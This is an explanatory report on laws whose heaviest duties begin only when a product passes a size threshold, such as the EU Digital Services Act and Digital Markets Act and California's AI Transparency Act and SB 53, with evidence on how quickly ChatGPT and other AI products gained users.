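# How fast AI products spread, and rules that apply only once a product is large

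## When rules begin only at scale

ChatGPT entered the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines, on 31 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The tier begins at an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had reported about 159.1 million for its search function, according to Search Engine Journal. That is more than three times the threshold.

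The rule that applied to ChatGPT is a scale trigger, also called an after-traction trigger. Under such a rule, a duty begins only when a product or firm passes a stated size, counted in users, revenue or customers. Many digital laws, and some newer laws on AI, keep their heaviest duties for products above such a line. Some AI products have gained users very quickly, which raises the practical question of whether those duties begin in time.

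The online retailer Shein is an example from outside AI. It first sold its own goods in several EU countries, then opened its site to other sellers in June 2023, which made it a platform under the DSA. In February 2024 it reported 108 million average monthly users in the EU. Two months later the Commission designated it, formally placing it in the stricter tier. These dates come from the European Commission's 2025 review of how the threshold has worked, *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*.

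A launch duty applies from the first day a product is on offer, whatever its size. A café, for example, has to follow food-hygiene rules from its first customer. An input trigger is a threshold on what went into a product. Under the EU's Seveso rules on industrial accidents, the operator of a site that holds more than a set quantity of a dangerous chemical has safety duties, however few customers it has. For AI the usual input is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, so a model can pass an input trigger before anyone has used it.

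One law can combine these types. The DSA's most basic obligations cover every provider of intermediary services (firms that carry, store or publish other people's material). Hosting services have more obligations, online platforms have more still, and only the very large services have the full set. A service with 44 million users in the EU therefore already has legal obligations, and the dispute over timing is about the heaviest ones.

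### Why legislators wait for size

The most familiar reason for a threshold is to spare small firms. Goldman and Miers (2021), in *Regulating Internet Services by Size*, point out that an established company already has compliance staff, easier access to capital and usually higher profits. The same rule costs a newcomer relatively more, raises the capital it needs to enter the market and delays the point at which it makes money. They add a reason of fairness, which they compare to progressive taxation: when competitors differ greatly in size, equal treatment may feel wrong. (Eric Goldman is a law professor; Jess Miers worked at Google on public policy at the time.)

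A user count, however, is a poor measure of a company's resources. Goldman and Miers cite Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, which in April 2021 ran one of the world's most popular websites with about 250 employees and 120 contractors. A threshold based on users would treat it as a large organization. They also note that internet companies aim to serve more people without hiring in proportion, so a firm with a small staff can have a very large number of users. In such cases, sparing small firms conflicts with protecting many users.

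Thresholds also help a supervisor with limited staff decide where to look. Goldman and Miers argue that if harm grows with a firm's size, regulating the biggest firms may yield the most benefit for the effort, especially in concentrated markets. The EU's threshold of 45 million users corresponds to a tenth of its population. According to the European Commission, legislators reasoned that a failure by a service that large can affect many people in several countries at once and may be hard to detect. By November 2025 the Commission had designated 23 platforms and two search engines, few enough for officials to follow each one individually.

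Finally, some harms grow with size. McKenna and Hartzog (2026), in *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, distinguish "scale is more" from "scale is different". In the first case, each use of a product does some harm and the total rises with the number of uses, though not always in a straight line. In the second, many uses produce a kind of harm that a few do not. One doorbell camera with face recognition identifies whoever comes to one door, while enough of them would leave few public places where anyone could stay anonymous. Racial bias in a single automated system may deny a person one opportunity, and the same bias in all of them can close off a whole career.

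If a chatbot harms a small fraction of its users, the harm begins with the first users, and a threshold determines how many people are exposed before the heavy duties start. If the harm appears only once a large share of the population relies on the same product, a threshold near that point loses little protection, provided the duties take effect promptly. McKenna and Hartzog stress that closer attention to scale is not necessarily an argument for more regulation. It may change how legislators regulate without changing how much.

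A user count also misses some harms that depend on size. *What is the harm in size?* (Broughton Micova, 2021) gives the example of car drivers, who each do little damage but together produce dangerous pollution. Minor harms can add up in the same way across several online services, none of them very large. A platform can also matter a great deal in one small country without reaching an EU-wide threshold. Broughton Micova wrote while the DSA was still a draft, and recommended letting national authorities flag such platforms and adding some measure of interconnectedness to the number of users. The final law kept a threshold based only on reach.

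Scale triggers are also slow to take effect, partly by design. Traffic jumps at holidays, after a viral success or when a search engine changes its ranking, so Goldman and Miers advise legislators to average monthly users over at least twelve months. They also advise giving a service time to comply after it crosses the threshold. Otherwise, a firm would have to pay for compliance in advance, even though it might never reach the threshold. Both recommendations are sensible for a firm that grows steadily, but if a product gains tens of millions of users in a few months, they delay the rules while it is growing fastest.

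### The dilemma of control and the pacing problem

The dispute has an older form, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, called the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its consequences to say what they should change. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car, as Croy recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 a government could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time those effects were plain, other technologies and habits had grown up around the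 car and change had become expensive.

Collingridge concluded that people should prefer decisions they can correct quickly and cheaply. Croy objects that nobody can estimate at the start what following that advice would cost: if no one in 1908 could anticipate smog, no one could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Genus and Stirling reply, in effect, that readers have interpreted Collingridge too narrowly, since he also recommended keeping several technical options open and avoiding dependence on a few very large units. Thresholds fit awkwardly with this advice. They let regulators learn from a product in use, but they apply only once the product is large, which is when Collingridge expected correction to be hardest.

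Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is real but not disabling. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and distinguishes knowledge of a technology from knowledge of its risks. A new engine can be poorly understood even though chemists have studied the pollutants in its exhaust for decades. Regulators managed risks of that kind fairly well, though only after millions of dirty cars were on the road. The article counts this as success only where the damage does not become irreversible before regulators act. It puts AI in a harder group, technologies so loosely defined that one name covers many activities with different risks, so a rule can easily cover the wrong activities. Much of the disagreement about AI is over which of its harms have a known mechanism, as car exhaust did in 1970,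 and which are still as poorly understood as car exhaust was in 1908.

Commentators often pair Collingridge's dilemma with the "pacing problem", as Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) does. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defined the pacing problem in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018): "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". That problem is about speed, but the dilemma would remain even if parliaments could legislate overnight, because they would still not know what to legislate.

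*ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) disputes a common version of the pacing problem, in which ChatGPT's arrival in late 2022 caught the drafters of the EU's AI Act unprepared. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated particular uses of AI and did not address general-purpose models, which people can put to thousands of uses. Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, and others said so in a public consultation in August 2021. EU governments had agreed on some obligations for general-purpose systems by late 2022, and negotiators settled a dedicated regime in December 2023. Uuk helped to shape those provisions and is hardly a neutral judge of them, but the sequence shows that legislators adjusted the bill while the technology developed. However, the obligations began to apply only in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them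 began only in August 2026, more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

The DSA, by contrast, dates from October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. The wait until 2026 came partly from the time ChatGPT needed to grow and partly from doubt over whether the DSA's categories covered chatbots at all. In November 2025, the European Commission was still writing about what would follow if it found AI systems to be online platforms or search engines. Passing laws faster would not remove this kind of delay, because it arises under a law already in force.

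### The argument for earlier duties

The case against scale triggers for AI comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI products can reach mass use within weeks or months.
2. Duties tied to scale start much later.
3. Serious harm occurs in between.
4. The duties would have reduced that harm.

So the triggers should act earlier.

Premise 1 would be false if the fast growth came only from how users are counted. Registered accounts include bots and people who tried a product once and left, so only regular use is good evidence. Premise 1 also uses the word "can", so a single product is enough to make it true, but a legislator needs to know how often such growth happens. Fast growth may not be special to AI either. The shopping platform Temu opened in the EU in April 2023 and reported about 93.7 million monthly users there by October 2024. If ordinary marketplaces grow like this, the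 argument applies to them too, and a special rule for AI would need another reason.

Whether a delay counts as "much later" depends on how fast the product grows. In ten months, a product that doubles every three months grows about tenfold, while one that grows by a tenth each year barely changes. Premise 2 would fail if regulators acted quickly relative to growth, if firms prepared for the duties before they had to, or if the duties that apply at launch already imposed the same requirements. The European Commission regards its process as fast and cites Shein and Temu as proof. It designated Shein only ten months after the company opened its marketplace, but by then Shein's reported users were already 2.4 times the threshold. That figure may overstate the speed of growth, since many of those people may have been customers of Shein's earlier retail business.

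Premise 3 requires that the product cause serious harm after it becomes large and before the duties start. The premise fails if the early harms are minor or easy to undo, or if the serious ones are of McKenna and Hartzog's "different" kind and emerge only years after the threshold, when the duties are already in force. Irreversible harm matters most here, because a late rule can still prevent future cases but cannot repair earlier ones.

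Premise 4 is the hardest to establish because it concerns something that did not happen, and a list of early harms does not support it. The duties that now apply to ChatGPT include assessing and reducing the risks it poses to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, elections and public security. Such an assessment may lead a company to change its product. It may also just document changes the company had already made, or miss a harm that nobody yet knew to look for, as Collingridge would have predicted. The best evidence would compare a product before and after its duties began, or similar products with and without them.

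Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the harm avoided outweighs the cost of earlier duties, including the cost to products that never become large. Duties could start earlier in several ways. A lower threshold would put new costs on mid-sized firms, while a shorter wait after the threshold would affect only firms that have already crossed it. Applying the heavy duties at launch would affect every new product, most of which will never have 45 million users anywhere.

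## How fast AI products reach mass use

Premise 1 is that AI products can reach mass use within weeks or months. People who argue about it often quote figures that measure different things. "Adoption" can mean the number of accounts, the number of regular users, the share of a population that uses a technology, or how much those people use it. A product can spread quickly by one of these measures and slowly by another.

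### Four meanings of adoption

A sign-up count is the total number of accounts people have opened. It rarely falls, because few people delete accounts they have stopped using. Sign-ups can also come in bursts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said ChatGPT gained a million sign-ups in an hour after the company added a new image generator in spring 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

Active users are the people who used a product during a stated period, usually a day, a week or a month. A longer period gives a higher count because it includes occasional users. In January 2023, an average of about 13 million people used ChatGPT each day, while analysts at the Swiss bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users, according to Cyprus Mail (2023). The monthly figure is nearly eight times the daily one.

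An adoption rate is the share of a population that uses a technology, whichever company supplies it. Researchers usually get it from surveys, and definitions vary. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) followed the web browsing of more than 200,000 US households and looked at which had ever used ChatGPT. That share can't fall, even if households stop using ChatGPT. Other researchers ask people whether they use the technology now, so their figures can fall.

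Depth of use is how often, for how long and for how many purposes people use a technology. Someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe and someone who worked with it all day each add one to a count of weekly users.

How long ChatGPT took to reach 100 million users depends on the measure. UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users in two months. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023, almost a year after launch, though ChatGPT may have passed that mark somewhat earlier. The survey in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that about two years after launch, 28% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used ChatGPT and 19% had used it in the previous week. ChatGPT spread quickly by all of these measures, but only the UBS estimate fits the phrase "weeks or months".

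### From launch to a billion users

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had a million users within five days, according to Fortune (2023), a number Altman announced himself. UBS estimated that it had 100 million users in January 2023, based on data from Similarweb, a firm that measures website traffic. OpenAI has given counts of weekly users since November 2023, but on no fixed schedule, and Willison (2024), in *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year*, remarked on how rare official figures were. Later counts appeared in Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion*, CTV News, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, and a report of 1.2 billion weekly users by the Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ, *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026).

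| Date | Weekly users, as OpenAI stated them | Average gain per month since the previous figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | – | Willison |
| August 2024 | 200 million | about 10 million | Willison |
| December 2024 | 300 million | about 30 million | Bick and colleagues |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | about 50 million | Digital Watch |
| August 2025 | 700 million | about 50 million | Digital Watch |
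| October 2025 | 800 million | about 50 million | Digital Watch |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million | about 20 million | CTV News |
| Around the start of September 2026 | 1 billion | about 15 million | OpenAI |
| 29 September 2026 | 1.2 billion | about 200 million | ПРАЙМ |

Most of these figures are round numbers with "more than" in front, and OpenAI chose when to announce them, so the monthly gains are rough. Some of the growth reported for September 2026 may have happened over the summer. Even so, growth was clearly uneven. Doubling time is the time a user count would take to double at its current rate of growth. ChatGPT took about nine months to go from 100 to 200 million weekly users. Over the next seven months, its doubling time was a little over five months. Going from 500 million to a billion then took 17 months. OpenAI's own managers misjudged the pace, as they had hoped for a billion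 weekly users by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). Uneven growth also makes it hard for others to forecast when a product will cross a threshold.

ChatGPT also reached "a billion users" on three different dates in 2026, depending on what was counted. Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* reported that Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use, put the ChatGPT app at a billion monthly users in May. OpenAI announced more than a billion active users on 31 July, the date given in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026), but that total covered all its products, including Codex, its programming tool. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users about a month later. The May figure is the closest match for a rule that counts monthly users, and the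 only one of the three from outside the company.

Earlier services grew much more slowly. TikTok took about nine months from its global launch to reach 100 million users and Instagram took two and a half years, according to the Sensor Tower data that Cyprus Mail cites. ZDNET's *ChatGPT just became the fastest-growing 'app' of all time* gives about five years each for Facebook and Google to reach 100 million. Facebook opened in February 2004 and announced a billion monthly users in October 2012, more than eight years later, so the six years that CTV News gives is too short. ChatGPT took about three and a half years to reach a billion monthly users.

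Comparing ChatGPT with Facebook makes ChatGPT's growth look more exceptional than it was. Fewer than a billion people were online in 2004, so Facebook could not have had a billion users then, and for its first two years it admitted mainly students. TikTok is a fairer comparison because it spread when billions of people already had smartphones. ChatGPT still reached 100 million users several times faster than TikTok, though that relies on comparing estimates from two different firms.

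Lists of record-breaking apps also leave out every product that never became large. ChatGPT is an extreme case even among AI products. In the spring of 2026, according to OpenAI, it had six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app. OpenAI's Codex had a little over 2 million weekly users when ChatGPT had more than 900 million.

Meta's Muse, an agent that carries out tasks for its user, is among the fastest of the recent launches. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half (CNA, "Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy", October 2026). That is roughly 220,000 accounts a day, close to ChatGPT's pace in its first five days. But ChatGPT then sped up, and by the end of its second month it was probably about ten times as large as Muse, although it was available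 in far more countries. Muse's figure counts sign-ups, so it includes people who never returned.

Sora, OpenAI's app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos, passed a million downloads in under five days in autumn 2025. New downloads then fell by about a third in December and by nearly half in January, according to data from the analytics firm Appfigures that TechCrunch reported in January 2026. Total downloads kept rising, so a rule based on them would have treated Sora as a growing product. This is a good reason to count active users instead, averaged over some months as the EU does.

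Premise 1 is true as worded because at least one AI product reached mass use in about two months. Most AI products stay small, so it would be false to say that they generally grow like this. Other kinds of products can also grow quickly, as Temu did in the EU.

### What population surveys add

Someone who uses three companies' chatbots appears in three user counts, so these counts cannot show what share of a population uses AI. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming measured that share with the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. They designed it to mirror the Current Population Survey, which the US government uses to calculate the unemployment rate. From 1984 the government also used that survey to ask people whether they used a computer for their job. Bick and his colleagues asked nearly the same question about generative AI ("Do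 you use Generative AI for your job?") and another about use outside work, and counted anyone who answered yes to either as a user.

More than 10,000 people took the survey in August and November 2024. They first read a definition of generative AI with examples such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and the quarter who had never heard of it skipped the remaining questions. The participants came from a commercial panel of about 15 million members, which is not a random sample of the country. The economists therefore invited people in proportions that matched the population by age, education, income and other traits, then weighted the answers to correct for the remaining differences.

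People who answer online surveys may also be quicker to try a chatbot, and weighting by age or income would not remove that bias. Bick and colleagues checked their result against a Pew Research Center survey that drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access. Pew found in February 2024 that 27% of adults under 65 had ever used ChatGPT, against 29% in Bick and colleagues' data some months later. The match is reassuring, but the comparison is not exact. Pew's figure should be higher because "ever used" is a looser test than "use", and lower because its survey was earlier.

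The economists compared technologies by the number of years since each one's first mass-market product. They counted from the IBM PC in August 1981 for the personal computer (PC), from the opening to commercial traffic in April 1995 for the internet, and from ChatGPT for generative AI. After two years, 39% of working-age adults used generative AI. PCs reached 20% after three years. The internet reached 20% after two years and 60% after seven.

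Nearly all of AI's lead over the PC came from use outside work. At work, 27% of employed people used generative AI in 2024, close to the 25% who used a computer in 1984. Outside work, the shares were 34% for generative AI and 5% for computers.

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* put adoption in late 2024 at nearly 40% in its working paper version and at 45% in the version published in *Management Science* in 2026. The difference reflects a revision rather than growth. Bick, Blandin and Deming's public tracker, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, gives 44.6% and 46.3% for the third and fourth quarters of 2024, when they ran the original surveys. The published abstract also describes AI adoption at work as faster than the PC's, while the working paper described the two as equally fast.

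Use has risen in every quarter of the tracker, reaching 51.9% in spring 2025 and 61.8% in spring 2026. It grew by about 2.5 percentage points a quarter over that year, so the five-point revision equals roughly half a year of growth. The revision does not change the overall conclusion, but it shows that a difference of a few points between two adoption rates means little.

In a second series, from S&P Global Market Intelligence (2025), 24% of US adults online used a generative AI tool in early 2024, 33% that autumn and 46% in late 2025. The tracker gives 55.9% for late 2025. Both series grew steadily by about ten to thirteen points a year, which is fast for a whole country but much slower than ChatGPT's growth in its first two months.

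Some groups also took up generative AI much sooner than national averages suggest. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey of students at one US liberal arts college, found that 9.4% of respondents had started using it for their studies before spring 2023 and 82.7% by autumn 2024. In South Korea, according to *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), adoption is roughly twice the US rate. Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, cites 2025 figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, showing that 32.7% of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU had used a generative AI tool, compared with 63.8% of those aged 16 to 24. The 32.7% amounts to roughly a hundred million people across all products.

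### How much the start date matters

How quickly AI seems to have spread compared with older technologies depends on the launch date chosen for each. Bick and colleagues date the PC from the release of the IBM PC because it was the first to sell more than a million units. They acknowledge that three popular computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, and that starting from that year would make the PC's spread look slower. They say they chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT what each technology's first mass-market product was.

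Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, keep 1995 as the start date for the internet but use earlier dates for the PC and generative AI. They date the PC from 1977 and generative AI from February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs. Measured from these dates, 45% of employed Americans used generative AI at work after seven years. The internet reached 42% at about the same age, and the PC took sixteen years to reach that level.

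AI spread faster than the PC whichever start dates are used. It took three and a half years counting from ChatGPT, compared with twelve for the PC, or seven years counting from GPT-2, compared with sixteen for the PC. Its lead over the internet at work depends on the start date. AI reached the internet's level in a little over half the time counting from ChatGPT, but in about the same time counting from GPT-2.

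For a scale trigger, it is better to measure AI's spread from the release of ChatGPT than from GPT-2, because the trigger depends on how quickly a product gains users once it is available to the public. GPT-2 was a model for people who could run code, and few others used it. Esposito and Zhang have a fair reason for starting with GPT-2, since the PC's spread is measured from early machines that hobbyists bought. The GPT-2 date is more relevant to how much warning legislators had.

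Cost is a larger problem for the comparison. A PC in the early 1980s was an expensive purchase, and getting online in the 1990s took a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT was free and ran on equipment people already owned. Deming, in The Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, called computers and the internet "base layers" on which generative AI could spread. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, likewise credit existing digital infrastructure, along with ease of use. (They work for Anthropic, which sells the Claude chatbot.)

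AI products spread quickly partly because of decades of earlier spending on phones, computers and broadband. This suggests that the next free online service with wide appeal could spread as quickly, whether or not it uses AI. Regulators still have to deal with rapid adoption, whatever its cause.

### Features and updates with no adoption curve

ChatGPT had to attract its users one by one, but a company that adds an AI feature to a product people already use can skip that stage. Google began showing AI Overviews, which are model-written summaries above the search results, to all US users in May 2024. In October 2024 it extended them to more than 100 countries and said they would have over a billion users a month. That took about five months, compared with three and a half years for ChatGPT. Users didn't have to sign up or choose the feature, because Google added it to the search engine they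 were already using.

Surveys are poor at detecting the spread of AI built into other software, because people can report only the AI they notice. In late 2024, 14% of respondents to a survey by Bick and colleagues reported using generative AI inside other software, such as Microsoft Copilot. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which collects adoption surveys, warns that self-reports may miss embedded use and tools such as autocomplete.

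New features within ChatGPT also spread through its existing user base. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, about 250 million people a week were dictating to ChatGPT or talking with it aloud by November 2026, more than ChatGPT's total weekly users in August 2024. ChatGPT's search function, whose EU user numbers led to its designation, also grew among people who already used ChatGPT.

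Model updates spread even faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in early July 2026, when ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users. When a company changes the model behind its default setting, the number of people interacting directly with the new model can go from zero to hundreds of millions within days, even if the product gains no users. Any fault in the update would spread just as fast.

Features and updates can therefore spread faster than "weeks or months", but only when the company already has a large audience. In the EU, many such companies already have designated services. Google Search has been in the DSA's strictest tier since 2023, so it already had that tier's duties when it added AI Overviews. Fast spread to existing users most strongly supports the argument for earlier duties when the host product is large but not yet designated, as ChatGPT was until August 2026.

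### The case that adoption is slow

Some researchers think the headline figures exaggerate how far AI has spread. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a technology changes society only as fast as people and organizations learn to work with it, which usually takes decades. They objected that the comparison with the PC ignored the price of a PC and how many hours people used each technology. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they called AI transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still argued that human and organizational change would set the pace of its effects.

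Electric motors supplied only a tenth of US factory power eight years after the Niagara transmission line opened in 1896, according to Esposito and Zhang, because factories had to redesign their layouts and production around them. AI has also spread more slowly among firms than among individuals. The US Census Bureau found that 3.7% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and 10% did in October 2025. When it then broadened the question to cover any business function, the share immediately rose to 17%. It had reached 24% by October 2026.

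The share of firms using AI understates how many workers have access to it, however. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the labor force worked at a firm that had adopted AI in some form. These figures are compatible because the share of firms mostly reflects small businesses. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but employ only about a quarter of workers, and large firms adopt AI more. Allen adds that executives may feel pressure to report AI use, which could raise the 78% figure.

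Evidence on how much people use AI gives stronger support to the view that it is spreading slowly. Allen's figures show that only 12% of workers used generative AI every day in late 2025, and in a survey of executives the most common answer was up to one hour of use a week. Bick and colleagues estimated in their published article that AI assisted between 1% and 7% of all US work hours in late 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that, counting both personal and work use, nearly 90% of users use these tools every week but only a quarter use them every day. It also notes that two surveys of work use show continued growth, while one shows a decline.

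Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call current adoption "widespread but shallow". They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they regularly did, and which of those involved generative AI. More than 20% of workers used it in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% did in only one out of six. No single task had a usage rate above 70%. AI use varies considerably even among people who do nearly the same work.

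People who use AI lightly at first may come to use it more. The same study found that experienced users apply AI to more tasks, and that people who use it for one task are more likely to use it for others. It explains this by arguing that learning to use the tool takes effort only once, after which each further use is easy. OpenAI has also reported that users send about 50% more messages a day six months after they join, according to TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026). If that figure covers only people who were still active after six months, it leaves out everyone who stopped using the product, and the growth for a typical newcomer would be smaller.

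Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for workplaces, where a firm must change its procedures, check its legal position and train its staff. It is weaker for chatbots used at home, where a teenager, for example, can ask for advice without waiting for any organization to adapt. Blank and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that 69% of messages in the consumer version of ChatGPT have nothing to do with work.

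### The kind of adoption a user threshold counts

A threshold such as the EU's is based on monthly active recipients, the people who use a service in a month, averaged over six months. Sign-ups do not count, so people who try an app and abandon it eventually drop out of the average. The threshold also applies to each service separately, so a hundred million people in the EU could use generative AI without any single product reaching the threshold of 45 million, if their use were spread over enough products.

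It also doesn't measure how much each person uses the product. Someone who asks one question a month counts as much as someone who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening. The evidence for slow diffusion and the evidence for fast growth can therefore both be right, because a product can cross a user threshold within months while most of its users hardly rely on it. The user count is a reasonable guide to how many people are exposed to harms from brief contact, such as a wrong answer about an election. For harms from heavy use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, it can understate or overstate exposure. A companion app with 5 million users in the EU who each spend hours a day on it would stay far below the threshold, while a search summary that people only glance at would cross it almost at once.

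## Which laws start at a size threshold, and what they count

Two EU laws have a threshold of 45 million monthly users, but they can take effect on the same product years apart. When such a law takes effect depends on what it counts, over what period, who does the counting, who decides that the product has crossed the threshold, and how long the company then has to comply.

### Thresholds that count users

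The Digital Services Act measures a service's size by its average monthly active recipients over six months, counting anyone who engages with the service at least once in a month, with or without an account. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) explains that companies count their own users and must publish the result at least every six months. Under Article 33, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the strictest duties apply only to services that have at least 45 million of these recipients and that the Commission has designated. The duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company, which gives OpenAI until January 2027, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

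If the EU's population changes by at least 5%, the Commission must reset the 45 million threshold to a tenth of the new population. It can also prescribe a counting method (legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines* reproduces both provisions). The category of service matters more than the exact threshold, because the tier covers only online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT entered it as a search engine because it can search the web. A chatbot that neither searches the web nor lets people publish to others could have 100 million users in the EU and still fall outside both definitions.

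The Digital Markets Act has a different purpose, which is to keep markets open when a few companies control access to customers. It calls such companies gatekeepers. Under the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), the Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets all of these conditions:

- It had an annual turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and it offers the same service in at least three member states.
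- The service had at least 45 million monthly active end users and 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU in the last financial year.
- The service met both of those user figures in each of the last three financial years.

The service must also belong to a list of ten "core platform services", among them search engines, social networks and operating systems. The 2022 text lists virtual assistants but not chatbots. Under the Act, a virtual assistant must give access to other services or control connected devices, so an agent that books a table would fit the definition more easily than a chatbot that only answers questions.

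The Act's rules for counting users are much more detailed than the Digital Services Act's. Companies start from data on logged-in users, add an estimate of people who use the service without logging in, and have to avoid counting one person twice across devices. The monthly average covers "the largest part of the financial year", so a company can leave out an unusual month, such as one in which its product goes viral. It can't leave out a year of steady growth or a peak that recurs every year, such as a sales promotion.

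A company that meets every condition has two months to notify the Commission. The Commission then has 45 working days from receiving complete information to designate it, and the company has six months after designation to comply. The company may argue that it is not a gatekeeper despite its size, which can lead to a longer investigation. If a chatbot launched in January 2026 and averaged more than 45 million users in that year and each of the next two, the presumption would first apply at the start of 2029, and the duties could begin as late as November of that year. The same three-year test applies to each further service of a company that is already a gatekeeper. The Commission can also designate a company that falls short of the thresholds, after a market investigation, and has a special procedure for "emerging" gatekeepers.

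California's AI Transparency Act had a much lower threshold of a million monthly visitors or users, but that threshold lasted only 59 days. The Act requires companies to embed hidden marks in images, video and audio that their AI systems produce, and to offer a free tool that checks for those marks. It does not apply to text. The duties began on 2 August 2026 after a seven-month postponement, according to Morgan Lewis's *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

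Each company had to work out for itself whether it met the Californian threshold, without being designated by an official, and had no waiting period once it did. If it got this wrong, the state attorney general or a city or county lawyer could sue for $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) set no averaging period or counting method, and left open whether the million people had to be in California and whether one busy month was enough. It also counted "visitors", who might look at a page without generating anything.

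On 30 September 2026 California enacted SB 1000, which removed the threshold with immediate effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that people in California can use, so its duties apply from launch. The state Senate had passed the bill by 33 votes to 1, and a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1000* (2026), listed no opponents.

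The committee's analysis makes no direct argument about size, but its examples of harm suggest why a threshold fitted the problem badly. They include apps that turn a photograph of a clothed classmate into a fake nude. People can build these apps cheaply on freely available models, and some probably never reach a million monthly users. SB 1000 also made the duties lighter for newcomers, so it is easier to accept that they apply from launch. A small company can now send its users to another firm's checking tool instead of building one, and no longer has to offer a visible label.

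California still has a size test for the platforms that distribute such content. The text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026) defines a large online platform as a social network, file-sharing service, mass messaging service or search engine that "exceeded 2,000,000 unique monthly users during the preceding 12 months". The wording is unclear on whether one month above two million is enough. From 1 January 2027 these platforms must detect the hidden marks and show users what they contain. Legislators were also considering a bill, AB 2713, that would change the platforms' duties.

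### Revenue on top of compute

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of the most powerful AI models. It concerns catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The law uses two tests to classify developers.

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that much. Fine-tuning and other later training count toward the total. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates (companies under common control), also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

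Every frontier developer has some duties, whatever its revenue. It must publish a short report when it releases a new model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and it may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk and include summaries of their risk assessments in the release report. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of risks from using their models internally.

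Developers apply both tests to themselves, and no regulator has to designate them. The revenue test covers the whole preceding calendar year, which adds a delay. If a frontier developer's revenue for 2027 passes $500 million in March, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028, nine months later. A company whose sales are growing that fast can anticipate the duties.

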